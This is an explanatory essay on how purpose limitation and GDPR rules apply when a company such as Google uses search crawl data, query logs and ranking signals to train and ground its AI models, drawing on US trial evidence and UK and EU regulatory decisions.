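# Purpose limitation inside AI companies that also run a search engine

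## What a search company collects and what purpose limitation asks of it

Under purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. The principle is part of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, and the United Kingdom has its own version. People also use the phrase more loosely for any commitment not to use material gathered for one job in another.

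Purpose limitation matters to search engines because some of the companies that run them now also train AI models. To answer searches, a search engine copies web pages and records what people type and click, and both are valuable for training. Google is the best documented case. Its search engine has held more than 90% of the European market for decades, according to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's 2026 account of its order that Google share search data with rivals. Google also builds Gemini, a family of AI models and a chatbot of the same name. Outsiders mostly learn from lawsuits and regulators how much of the search engine's data goes into the models.

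### What a search engine holds

A search engine uses a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. Google's crawler, Googlebot, feeds an index, the catalogue that the search engine consults to answer queries. No search engine can operate without an index, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), calls this crawled content "Search Content". The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, from June 2026, defines it as publisher content that Google gathers through Googlebot or any other crawler doing the same job for search. The notice counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, including a local bakery as well as the BBC.

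Search logs record how people use the engine. The European Commission requires Google to share log data that includes the query, the language and type of device, the addresses of the results the person viewed, their positions on the page, and what the person did with them. Google's own copy also contains usernames, IP addresses, exact times and search histories, which it must remove before sharing. The text of a query can itself reveal personal information. The Commission's filters check for full names, passwords, street addresses and bank account numbers, presumably because people type these into a search box. A query often concerns somebody other than the person typing. The Commission's example is a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, which contains data about him as well as about the user.

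The company uses the pages and the logs to compute search signals, which are scores such as how good a page is or how likely it is to be spam. A page that people open and abandon within seconds might score worse than one they stay on. In the US antitrust case against Google, the court found that Google uses user data at every stage of search, from crawling and indexing to retrieval and ranking, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025).

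A search engine doesn't need account data, but a company like Google also has users' email, location and photos, all tied to the same login.

### Three points at which a model can use it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from billions of documents. If one of them is a local newspaper's report of a flood, the finished model may be able to describe the flood, with no record that the knowledge came from that newspaper.

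After pretraining, engineers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. To make the model better at picking a useful source, for instance, a search company could use several hundred thousand queries paired with the results people chose.

Grounding gives a model retrieved text to answer from, without changing the model. When someone asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays, for example, the software runs a search, fetches the museum's page and passes the text to the model, which uses it to write the answer.

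If the museum withdraws its page from grounding, later answers stop drawing on it, but withdrawing the page from training doesn't remove it from models already trained on it. Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of future fine-tuning of the models behind its AI search features, but that removing pages already added to those models would not be feasible. The CMA accepted this, and its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* let such material stay. So a company has to keep a promise about training from the start, because it can't easily fix a breach afterwards.

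The meaning of terms such as "training" is not fully settled. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), published in January, proposed controls over grounding inside search, and over both training and grounding outside it. Publishers objected that Google could still fine-tune its search models on pages withdrawn from grounding. Google replied that it also used these models for other search tasks, such as ranking, so leaving pages out of fine-tuning could make it worse at judging their relevance. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the final decision in June, sided with the publishers, and "training" in the UK rule now includes fine-tuning. Google's objection still matters because it shows that one model can serve two purposes at once, so data that a company keeps separate can still be combined in the model.

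The word "search" raises a similar difficulty. The CMA distinguishes generated answers inside the search engine, such as AI Overviews (the summaries among Google's results) and AI Mode (a version of search built around longer generated answers), from services outside it. Those include the Gemini chatbot and Vertex AI, which lets other companies' software use Google's models. Google told the regulator that Search is an integrated product, not a collection of separable features, and in May 2026 it announced further AI additions to Search, including agents. If a company collected its data for "search", every such addition expands that purpose without the company having to move any data.

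### Why one company is harder than two

Article 5 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. A company may still use data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one, and European law has a five-factor test for that. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with the article, so on paper the burden of proof is already on the company.

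If a search company wanted to give its logs to an AI laboratory it did not own, the two would need an agreement about what the laboratory could do with them, and somebody would have to send the files. The laboratory would have its own staff and lawyers, so at least two organisations might notice if the files turned up in the wrong project. If the laboratory is part of the search company, one engineer only has to give another permission to read a table.

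UK regulators make the same distinction between outside firms and internal transfers. In *Data sharing covered by the code*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, explains that a company hiring an outside firm to process personal data must have a written contract with it, and that the firm may act only on documented instructions. When one part of an organisation passes data to another, "by the controller to itself", the ICO does not regard it as data sharing, and its data-sharing code does not apply. The internal transfer therefore lacks both the contract and the scrutiny of a second organisation. The ICO adds that the other duties in data protection law still apply, and these include purpose limitation.

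The GDPR may encourage companies to keep data in-house. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, argued that the law favours companies with a direct relationship to their users and pushes firms to use data internally, since they must vet outsiders and bind them by contract. That makes sense as privacy policy because fewer outsiders get the data, but it also leaves fewer people able to check how the company uses it. Hoofnagle and his colleagues saw the data protection officer as a counterweight. The officer is an employee with something like tenure whose job includes documenting what the company actually does with data, and they expected this to make abuses harder to hide. Those records are useful once a regulator demands them, but until then they stay inside the company.

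Two recent decisions set conditions on sharing search data between companies. Under the European Commission's order of July 2026, a rival that receives Google's search data may use it only to improve its own search service. The rival may not train general-purpose AI models on the data and must keep it in a ring-fenced environment. An independent auditor must check the recipient before any data arrives, again within six months, and then at least once a year. The US District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), required companies that want Google's data to requalify every year. The government had suggested audits instead, but the court replied that "audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight", and that the damage would probably have happened by the time anyone had grounds for an audit.

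Google itself asked for the yearly requalification, arguing that the "incentives for mischief" among companies receiving such data would be enormous. That seems right, and the incentive comes from the data's value, which is the same when the person holding it works for Google. Google does have reasons for care that a newcomer lacks, because the people in the logs are its own users and regulators on two continents are watching it. But the conditions above apply to handing data over, so they don't cover Google's own engineers when they read the logs. Those engineers are limited by general law and Google's internal rules.

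### Two promises, to two sets of people

Companies make two different promises about this material, and public discussion often runs them together.

The first commitment is to people, about their personal data. In November 2024, Axios reported in *What Google's AI knows about you* that Google says it does not use people's Gmail inboxes, location data or search queries to train its foundation models (the large general-purpose ones), but that conversations with Gemini typically are used for training, subject to the user's settings. If this statement were false, a regulator could take it up under the GDPR. Because the statement covers only foundation models, it leaves room to use this data for other models, such as one that corrects spelling in queries or ranks results. Few people would expect a search engine to run those without looking at searches.

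The second is to website owners, about their pages. It rests on robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists what crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers originally followed it as a courtesy. Google also recognizes an entry there, Google-Extended, that lets a site refuse to have its pages used for training Gemini and for grounding outside search. Copyright may give owners a further claim, depending on the country. In June 2026 the CMA used UK competition law to order Google to give publishers effective controls over both training and grounding, and not to rank their pages lower in the ordinary results for using them. The deadline is 3 December 2026, and page-by-page control over grounding is due three months later. The CMA could impose this order only after finding that Google has "strategic market status", a form of entrenched market power. The order binds no other company and covers only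 AI output that Google shows to people in the UK.

The two promises are easy to confuse. The CMA defines Search Content by the reason Google collected it, which sounds like purpose limitation, and groups such as Movement for an Open Web told the regulator that publishers had agreed to crawling only so that Google could display and link to their work. That is purpose limitation in the loose sense. The GDPR gives a shoe shop no say over its product pages, because they contain no personal data. A man named in a newspaper's court report can't edit the newspaper's robots.txt, so he has to rely on data protection law. Both promises apply to that article, and a search company could break either one without breaking the other.

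Search signals fit badly under both. A spam score is something Google works out about a page, so it probably isn't "publisher content" in the CMA's sense, though the CMA doesn't address the point in its notice or its notes. It isn't clearly personal data either. The ICO gives the example of a travel business that publishes how passenger numbers differ between Fridays and Tuesdays, which falls outside data protection law because nobody can identify an individual from it. A quality score averaged over the clicks of many thousands of people may fall outside the law too. But the clicks were personal data, and calculating the score was a use of them, so somebody should be able to name the purpose of that use.

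### Who is in this position

Google is the largest company that both runs a general search engine and trains its own models, and the one under the most legal pressure. A US court held in 2024 that it had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, and the CMA designated it in October 2025. Microsoft does the same on a smaller scale, with Bing and its own AI models. It has had to disclose far less about its search business, so much less is known about what passes between its search and AI businesses.

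OpenAI had its models and its chatbot, ChatGPT, before it had search. By December 2025 the US court had listed it, with Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, among the companies that already compete with Google in search or intend to. The court had also found that chatbots grounded in search do a job similar to a search engine's. The European Commission's order lets chatbots with search functions apply for Google's data. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, September 2026) reports a CMA proposal under which AI assistants could appear on the screen where Chrome users choose a search engine. A chatbot company that gains search users builds up its own search logs. If it also takes Google's data, it will have to keep that data out of its own model training. Google faces the same problem with its search data, but the chatbot company would also have a compulsory auditor.

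Google has no such auditor under the UK rule. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires it to report how it assessed its own compliance, including "whether any internal or external audits have been carried out", with their methods and results. The CMA can demand evidence if the reports raise concerns. Publishers and users can't, and from the outside, a true claim of separation would look much the same to them as a false one. The question is what would make a company's claim believable to them.

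## How search data reaches AI models

Most of what outsiders know about how search data reaches AI models came out in court in Washington. After ruling against Google in the search monopoly case, Judge Amit Mehta held a hearing in April and May 2025 to decide on remedies. The government argued that the monopoly was also helping Google in AI, so its lawyers questioned Google executives under oath about how the company trains Gemini. In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) published a remedies opinion with findings on the subject. The proposed findings that the US Department of Justice (2025) submitted after the hearing are more detailed and quote internal Google documents that remain partly secret, but they are one side's argument, and the judge didn't accept all of it.

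### From the search crawler to the training corpus

Google uses Googlebot's copies of web pages for AI as well as search. It stores them in a repository called Docjoins, whose main collection holds public web documents that Googlebot visited at least once in the last few months. Google uses Docjoins to build a dataset called the Google Common Corpus, and the District Court found that Google uses this corpus to pretrain Gemini.

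Google employees described Common Crawl, the public archive that many AI developers start from, as much smaller than Google's own AI dataset. Common Crawl had just over three billion documents when they compared the two, but the public version of the opinion leaves out Google's number. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), Google employees attributed the larger size of their dataset partly to "the willingness of content publishers to have their content crawled by Googlebot" so that they would appear in search results.

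Engineers filter the data they collect before training on it. Gregory Durrett, a computer scientist who testified for the government, used the open dataset DCLM as an example. Its makers started from Common Crawl, removed bad pages with simple rules, deleted duplicates, and used a small trained model to choose among the remaining pages. They kept 0.14% of the original data. Because so little remains, the choice of filter has a large influence on what the model knows. Google also filters its corpus, and at this stage it removes pages from sites that have opted out through Google-Extended.

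### Search scores as a training filter

A company can also use its search ranking signals to sort training data. Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* (2025) quotes an internal email about training Gemini, in which a Google employee wrote that search signals would help the team "upweight good authoritative pages and downweight the spammy untrustable ones". Upweighting a page gives it more influence in training, for instance by showing it to the model more often. Engineers could use spam scores to leave out, for example, a site that sells fake handbags and fills its pages with copied text.

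Sorting a training corpus by site scores that depend on clicks lets people's behaviour affect a model without any query or click entering the training set. If visitors' clicks have lowered a medical site's score, the model trains on less of that site's text.

How far Google has gone with this is uncertain. According to the US Department of Justice, the files behind the Google Common Corpus contain "Search metadata and signals powering the internals of Google Search", and Google employees described some of those signals as very sensitive because they derive from aggregated user behaviour. The department also said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied the value of the signals for pretraining and got approval to filter data and train models with them. But according to the internal proposal that describes the files, Search was "clearly not willing" to share signals based on aggregated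 user data with any other product, and showing parts of the dataset to customers would need further approval. The approval and the refusal may concern different signals or different dates. Together they suggest that Google restricted this data internally and that somebody could lift the restriction. They don't establish that DeepMind trained any released Gemini model this way.

Google told Axios that search queries don't train its foundation models. That could be accurate even if Google had used search signals to choose every page in the training corpus, because the statement covers queries, not the scores Google computes from the behaviour of the people who typed them.

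### One model, two divisions

DeepMind pretrains the base Gemini model, and other parts of Google train it further for their own products. The search division does this for AI Overviews. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the court that the feature runs on a custom Gemini-based model.

Eli Collins, a vice-president at DeepMind, testified that Google's opt-out from AI training covers DeepMind's work. Diana Aguilar, a government lawyer, asked whether the search organisation, once it had the Gemini model, could train on data that publishers had opted out of AI training. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied, according to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025), an updated version of the story, reports more broadly that other organisations at Google can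 further train the models for their products.

When a newspaper opts out through Google-Extended, its pages stay in Google's storage because search needs them. DeepMind's engineers filter them out of one training run, but the search division's engineers may use them in the next. Collins's qualification, "for use in search", means the resulting model is supposed to stay in search products, but a publisher who thought they had refused AI training might have expected a limit on the training itself.

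Aguilar then produced a document dated 26 August 2024 and titled "Search GenAI <> Gemini v3". According to the document, Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens (short words or pieces of words) by filtering out material that publishers had opted out. Judge Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed 50% of the tokens, and Collins confirmed that they had.

Publishers cannot have withdrawn half of Gemini's training data, because the 160 billion tokens must be a smaller, selected pool. Common Crawl has about three billion documents, and Google's corpus is larger. If 160 billion tokens were spread over just three billion documents, each document would average about 53 tokens, or roughly forty words. FineWeb, an open dataset made from Common Crawl in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens, more than ninety times as many.

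The document's title suggests that the pool belonged to Google's search division. In its responsive findings, the US Department of Justice cited an exhibit that appears to be the same document and described it as being about pretraining "Search Gemini models". The data available for those models included search sessions, YouTube videos, anonymised queries from Navboost (a Google ranking system built on clicks) and the pages that the Google-Extended filter had removed. The most likely reading is that Google was working out what its search division could add to Gemini, and that opt-outs would have removed half of one batch of text if they had applied to the search division. Sites with the most carefully written text may also be the most likely to opt out, but this is a guess.

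The government asked the judge to make Google let publishers opt out of having their pages used for its AI models and products. He declined because he considered the remedy unrelated to Google's offense, which was buying exclusive distribution for its search engine. American publishers therefore did not get the opt-out, despite Collins's testimony.

### Queries, clicks and the models behind AI answers

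Google has trained its ranking models on search logs for years and has never said it avoids this. The logs also help Google decide which websites to crawl and how often, according to a passage of the opinion that Search Engine Roundtable quoted.

A search session is more useful to an engineer than a single query. If somebody searches for "boiler pressure low", opens the top result, comes straight back and types "combi boiler pressure low how to refill", the engineer can see in the log that the result failed and what the person wanted. Engineers can use thousands of such sequences to train a model to interpret vague questions.

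Phiroze Parakh, a senior director of engineering at Google, said in a deposition that the company used search data to pretrain the model that writes AI Overviews. Google also used feedback from users to train a separate model that decides whether to show an overview. Citing the same deposition, the US Department of Justice said that DeepMind pretrains the base model, and Google then pretrains the AI Overviews version further on user queries. The department also said that Google samples query sessions and uses quality signals in this work. Engineers then fine-tune the result into a model called MAGIT. The government's expert said Google trains MAGIT on user queries and search results.

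The court was more cautious about the base model. According to the search consultant Marie Haynes's summary of the opinion, Google does not train Gemini on users' click and query data; it considered pretraining on search data and concluded that the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Collins's testimony is consistent with this. Aguilar showed him a comment by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had wondered how much better a model trained with search data, including rankings, would be than one trained without it. Asked whether Google ever built such a model, Collins said, "Not that I'm aware."

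Collins and Parakh don't contradict each other, since Collins was talking about DeepMind and Parakh about the search division. But Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* criticized the court's finding, objecting that the judge had dismissed Google's data advantages in training its models. The government's best evidence is an entry called "Search augmented QA" in the list of datasets for pretraining the third version of Gemini. Collins testified that Google prepared it from a dataset named Aquarium, which the Justice Department counts as user data. If people typed the questions in it into Google, the base model did learn from search logs, and the court's finding holds only on a narrow reading. If Google wrote the questions itself and used its search engine to find the answers, the dataset may contain no user data. The name fits either possibility. The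 judge heard the evidence and found for Google, so the finding deserves some weight, but I trust it less than Parakh's admission, which was against his employer's interest.

### Grounding and the logs it creates

Google also uses search data to ground the Gemini app's answers. Its FastSearch system picks a short list of pages using a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed. The court found that FastSearch is faster than ordinary search because it retrieves fewer documents, but that its results are somewhat worse.

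Google sells other companies a version of grounding, in which a model uses search results to answer a question, through Vertex AI. These customers receive information from the results but not the ranked list, which Google says it withholds to protect its intellectual property. The Gemini app uses the same service and gets more from it, including parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Google declined OpenAI's request for a grounding partnership.

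AI search also produces new data, because every grounded answer begins with a question. Google's documentation for website owners describes a technique called query fan-out, in which the model turns one question into several related searches. Pichai testified that users ask longer questions in AI Mode than in ordinary search, and Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, said that the number of US queries had grown by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews arrived. A long question reveals more about the person than three keywords would. If the user has the history setting on, Google saves the question and the AI's answer, and may use that history to train models.

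Microsoft, which gets fewer search queries, seems to have the same dependence. Its chatbot, Copilot, grounds some answers on Bing. In testimony that the US Department of Justice collected, Microsoft's Michael Schechter said that Bing gets few local queries, so Copilot might not know how to phrase a good search for nearby pizza restaurants because it "just hasn't seen enough of the Bing queries". That implies that Bing's logs help Copilot write its searches, though Schechter didn't describe how Copilot gets the data.

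### What Google says now

Google's public statements have changed since the trial, and they don't all cover the same models. In 2024, the year of its statement to Axios, Google also told users on a help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that it used people's interactions with Search, including what they searched for, to develop generative AI in Search and "the related machine learning technologies". Both statements could be true, but someone who read only the Axios statement would probably have concluded that their searches trained no AI at all. On the 2026 version of the help page, Google says it uses future searches to improve Search's generative AI models, and that this may include searches by people who are signed out.

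Google stores each question that an AI Overview answers and can use it when it next trains the model, which may be months later. Answering the question doesn't itself change the model.

Euronews (2026) reported in July that Google was introducing new settings for its search services, including Maps, Translate and News. On the help page for the main setting, *Find & manage Search Services History*, Google says it uses saved history to improve its services, "such as training generative AI models", and refers to its privacy policy. It doesn't limit this to models inside Search. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 statement unless Google still keeps this history away from its foundation models, and Google doesn't promise this on the help page.

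Google disconnects search data from the user's account before training on it, runs filters meant to remove identifying and sensitive information, and keeps the training copy for up to four years. It doesn't train generative models on the search history of accounts that schools provide. Anyone else can turn the setting off, and their new searches then won't train generative AI unless they send feedback. Google can still use older history that they haven't deleted, and it continues to collect data that isn't tied to an account.

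According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the new setting copies a person's earlier choice for a setting called Web & App Activity. Few people will therefore have made a new decision about it. Someone who left Web & App Activity on years ago, perhaps to get better restaurant suggestions, now has a history that Google may use to train generative AI.

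The EU's AI Act also requires a formal disclosure for the general models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. On web pages, Google writes that its crawlers find information for building search indexes, perform "other product specific crawls" and gather material for analysis. That is consistent with the trial evidence, but Google doesn't say there that a page fetched for search can end up in a training corpus. On user data, Google writes that it trains AI models on data from users of its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps". It doesn't mention Search, but "such as" doesn't rule it out. These models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, well before the new history setting, so the summary can't show what Google does with searches saved under that setting.

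In the summary, Google also says that Google-Extended covers the Gemini app and Google's platform for business customers. It doesn't list Search, which matches what Collins told the court. It also doesn't name the customised model behind AI Overviews. For a publisher who wants to know what trained that model, the best source so far is the trial transcript.

The summary describes another possible path, which the trial did not address as far as the opinion shows. Google says it may use fine-tuned versions of internal models to generate synthetic text for training. If Google had fine-tuned one of those models on search data, the synthetic text could pass on some of what the model had learned, even if no query or opted-out page reached the new model directly. Google doesn't name the internal models, so this is only a possibility, but a rule that controls datasets and ignores model outputs would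 miss it.

### A news report and a health query

Suppose a regional newspaper in England reports that a manufacturer has recalled a batch of epilepsy tablets. The newspaper allows Googlebot because it wants readers, but blocks Google-Extended. A pregnant woman who is signed in to her Google account searches for "epilepsy tablets recall pregnant" and opens the report.

Googlebot has already copied the article into Google's storage with the newspaper's permission. According to Google, DeepMind's filter should exclude the article the next time DeepMind pretrains Gemini. If another site has republished the text without the same refusal, that copy can still be included. Collins confirmed that the search division can train on the original for AI Overviews, and an overview can quote from it. In Britain, the CMA's order is meant to let the newspaper refuse both uses. An American newspaper has no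 such order to rely on, and Haynes concluded after reading the opinion that leaving AI Overviews would essentially mean leaving search.

The woman's query goes into the search logs, where Google can use it to train its ranking models. Google has made no promise against this, and she would probably be glad if it helped the next person find the recall notice faster. Google can also use the query to improve the generative models in Search. She could have stopped this by turning off Search Services History, but she never changed the old setting, so the new one is on. Before training, Google removes the link to her account and runs its filters. Her query contains no name or address. The filters might treat "epilepsy" and "pregnant" as sensitive, but removing those words would leave only "tablets recall", which wouldn't teach a model much.

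Until recently she could have pointed to Google's statement that it did not train its foundation models on searches. Now her main protections are the switch and data protection law, which has stricter rules for health information in Britain and the EU.

Google can separately combine her click with everyone else's clicks on the article to adjust the page's scores, which feed ranking and may help select what an AI model reads. Turning off the setting might not stop this, because Google says it continues to use data that isn't associated with an account. The newspaper can't stop it either, even though the scores are for its page.

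If she had asked the Gemini app the same question, the separate Gemini Apps setting would have covered the conversation, and Google typically does train on those chats. The model would probably have turned her question into one or more searches. The newspaper's refusal does apply there, so Google shouldn't base the answer on the paper's report, and she would have to learn about the recall from another site.

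## When European data protection law allows the reuse

A query such as "epilepsy tablets recall pregnant" is personal data as long as Google can connect it to the woman who typed it. Before Google may train a model on her query in the EU, it has to satisfy each of several GDPR rules. It must have had a specific purpose when it collected the query. If training is a different purpose, the two must be compatible. Google also needs one of the six legal grounds for processing in Article 6, such as consent. And because the query reveals something about her health, Article 9 forbids Google to process it unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

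Google disconnects searches from accounts before it trains on them, but the law may still apply. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key, yet not for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. An outside laboratory that received only the queries, without the account links, might therefore fall outside the GDPR. Google would find this harder to argue for DeepMind, because the same company has the original logs.

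### Whether the first purpose was specific enough

Companies have a reason to describe their purposes broadly. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), confirmed that compatibility is at issue only when the new purpose differs from the original one. If a company could give "developing technology" as its purpose for collecting searches, training almost any model would fall under that purpose, and the company would never have to assess compatibility.

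A company can't get around the limits on reuse by stating a broad purpose, because the law requires a specific one. The Court added that a company must settle its purposes by the time it collects the data, and must state them clearly. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that advised on EU data protection law until 2018, explained how much detail it expected in its Opinion 03/2013. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), a law firm's summary, reports the regulators' advice to divide general purposes into sub-purposes and avoid labels such as "marketing", "IT-security" and "further research". The regulators also considered "improving users' experience" too vague without more detail. "Improving our services" is hardly more precise, and "developing new technologies" is less precise because it doesn't refer to the service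 that the person is using.

Ecommerce Europe, a trade association for online retailers, objected to part of this, telling regulators that companies improve things like login security and ease of use for their customers' benefit as well as their own. That is fair, and it can help a company later, when its interests are weighed against those of its users, but it doesn't make the purpose any more specific.

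Developers of general-purpose models can more reasonably object that a model able to translate, summarise and write code has no single use to declare in advance. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party and brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), now the main European guidance on AI training. The EDPB accepted that a developer may not know the final use at an early stage, but said that some of the context should already be clear. It said regulators should expect the developer to explain what type of model it is building, what the model should be able to do, and whether it is for internal use or for sale. By that standard, the phrase "training generative AI models" on Google's help page is a start because it names the activity, but it doesn't identify the models or the products.

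A new notice also can't change the purpose for which a company collected data it already has. If somebody searched in 2021, the purposes Google stated in 2021 still apply to that search, even if a 2026 help page announces a new one. To train on that older history, Google has to show that training is compatible with the purposes it stated then, or ask for consent.

### Whether training is compatible with search

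The case that best explains compatibility involves Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. After a technical failure in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It left the copy in place for nearly 18 months, until an ethical hacker accessed the data of some 322,000 people. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forint, around €248,000.

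In Digi's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that purpose limitation applies to a company's choice of internal systems, because copying data into a new internal database counts as "further processing". The Hungarian court that heard Digi's appeal had doubted that the principle applied. A search company with an AI laboratory therefore has to meet the purpose limitation principle when it transfers data between the two, even if the data never leaves the company.

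When the purposes differ, and the company has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) tells it to consider five things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, including whether it is sensitive or concerns criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for those people
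- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The list isn't exhaustive and the factors have no fixed weights. The Court said they reflect a need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and that the new use shouldn't depart from what customers legitimately expect. Digi's test database met this standard, subject to the Hungarian court's checks, since errors in the customer records could have disrupted the service customers were paying for. But keeping the copy after the repair broke a separate GDPR rule that limits how long a company may store data. Digi said it had forgotten to delete the database, which the Court considered irrelevant.

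This judgment allows a search company to do a good deal. Running last month's queries through a new ranking system to see whether it breaks is close to what Digi did. Training a chatbot on them is further from Digi's case, because the search engine can answer queries without the chatbot, but it is hard to tell how much further. The Article 29 Working Party (2013) saw value in allowing some additional use within limits, as a compromise between predictability and flexibility, which leaves room to argue either that the training is allowed or that it isn't. The EDPB's AI opinion names Article 6(4) as a provision that may matter for AI models but does not analyze it. Anyone applying the five factors to search logs therefore has to argue largely by analogy with Digi's test database.

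### The legal basis

A recital in the GDPR's preamble suggests that a company can reuse data for a compatible purpose under the legal basis it had for collecting the data. This is of limited help to a search company that collects queries under its contract with the user, on the grounds that it can't return results without them, because the Court of Justice of the European Union reads the contract ground narrowly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, its 2023 judgment on Facebook's data practices, the court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the service, not merely useful. Personalised content on Facebook didn't appear to meet that standard. Nor did the use of data from Meta's other services, since people could use each service on its own under a separate agreement. A search engine can return results without using queries to train an assistant, so the contract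 ground probably wouldn't cover that training.

A company can in principle rely on consent to reuse data, even if it dominates its market. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in a case that grew out of a 2019 decision in which, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding*, the German competition authority prohibited Meta from combining user data from several sources without consent. Under the ruling, reproduced in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users agreed freely, and the company has to prove that they did. A search engine with more than 90% of the market is poorly placed to prove this. Hoofnagle and colleagues explained that the GDPR is sceptical of take-it-or-leave-it consent and that its basic principles continue to apply after someone has agreed.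 A setting that Google copied over from an older one would be weak evidence that users agreed to have their data used to train a model.

The usual legal basis for training is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The company must have a lawful, clearly described and real interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override it. The EDPB accepts developing a conversational assistant as an example of such an interest. Most disputes will be about the other two conditions.

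The EDPB says that processing personal data is unnecessary if a company could reach the same goal with a model that involves no personal data. Regulators should also look at how much data the company uses. The Court has become stricter about quantity. The National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024) reported an October 2024 ruling on the data that Meta gathers about people outside Facebook. The Court held that the GDPR's data minimisation principle bars Meta from using all of its data for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. The principle also covers training, for which Google keeps a copy of searches for up to four years.

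The balance depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB says that a sentence in a privacy policy doesn't settle this, and that regulators should consider the company's relationship with its users, the kind of service and the privacy settings on offer. In the Facebook case, the Court accepted that "product improvement" might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' rights, especially children's, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. This is the closest the Court has come to ruling on "improving our services". A company that runs a search engine can point out that Meta was also tracking people across other companies' websites, which is more intrusive than logging what people type into the company's own search box.

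A company can also shift the balance in its favour by limiting the effect on people. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, replacing names with invented ones, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. It says measures the law already requires don't count towards this. Google's off switch probably does count, because people can use it without giving a reason, while the GDPR's right to object requires reasons relating to their situation. The switch counts for less if people don't know it exists.

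### Searches about health, politics and religion

Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the processing of sensitive data, doesn't include legitimate interests among its exceptions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union reads the article broadly. In the Facebook case, it held that recording visits to certain websites can reveal sensitive information, whether about the user or somebody else. The rule therefore also covers a mother's search about her son's epilepsy. Visiting a website doesn't make the information public, and typing into a search box is, if anything, more private.

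The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Every large search log contains at least one query about an illness. Read literally, the rule would stop a search engine from using its logs for anything, including ranking, without explicit consent from everyone in them.

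The Court avoided an equally drastic result for web pages. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about links to old news reports, it held that a search engine must comply with Article 9 within the limits of its responsibilities and powers, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. It is unsettled whether the same leniency extends to query logs, and the argument for it is weaker there because the search company designed the log and decides how long to keep it.

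Google's other defence is filtering. If it can remove sensitive queries before training, the mixed-data rule may not apply to the rest. Filtering works for a query like "epilepsy tablets", but less well for searches that may suggest a health condition only in combination, such as a particular clinic's opening hours, a bus route to it, and how to ask an employer for time off.

### Statistics, research and changes to the law

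The GDPR treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the company has suitable safeguards. Training a language model is statistical in the technical sense, and the EDPB describes a model's parameters as representing statistical relationships in the training data, but the legal sense is narrower. According to the GDPR's preamble, the result of statistical processing is aggregate data, and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. This definition covers a table of how often people search for flu remedies in each region, but not a chatbot that can sometimes repeat a sentence from its training data.

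The Working Party drew a similar line in 2013. According to a law firm's summary of its opinion, kept by the domain name coordinator ICANN, when big-data processing directly affects individuals, "specific opt-in consent will almost always be necessary". The opinion treated the search for general trends differently. The research exception raises the same difficulty. A Google team that tests whether clicks improve a model and publishes the results may be doing research, but the exception probably doesn't cover the product that the company then trains on the same clicks. Even where the exception applies, it settles only compatibility, so the company still needs a legal basis and, for any sensitive data, a condition under Article 9.

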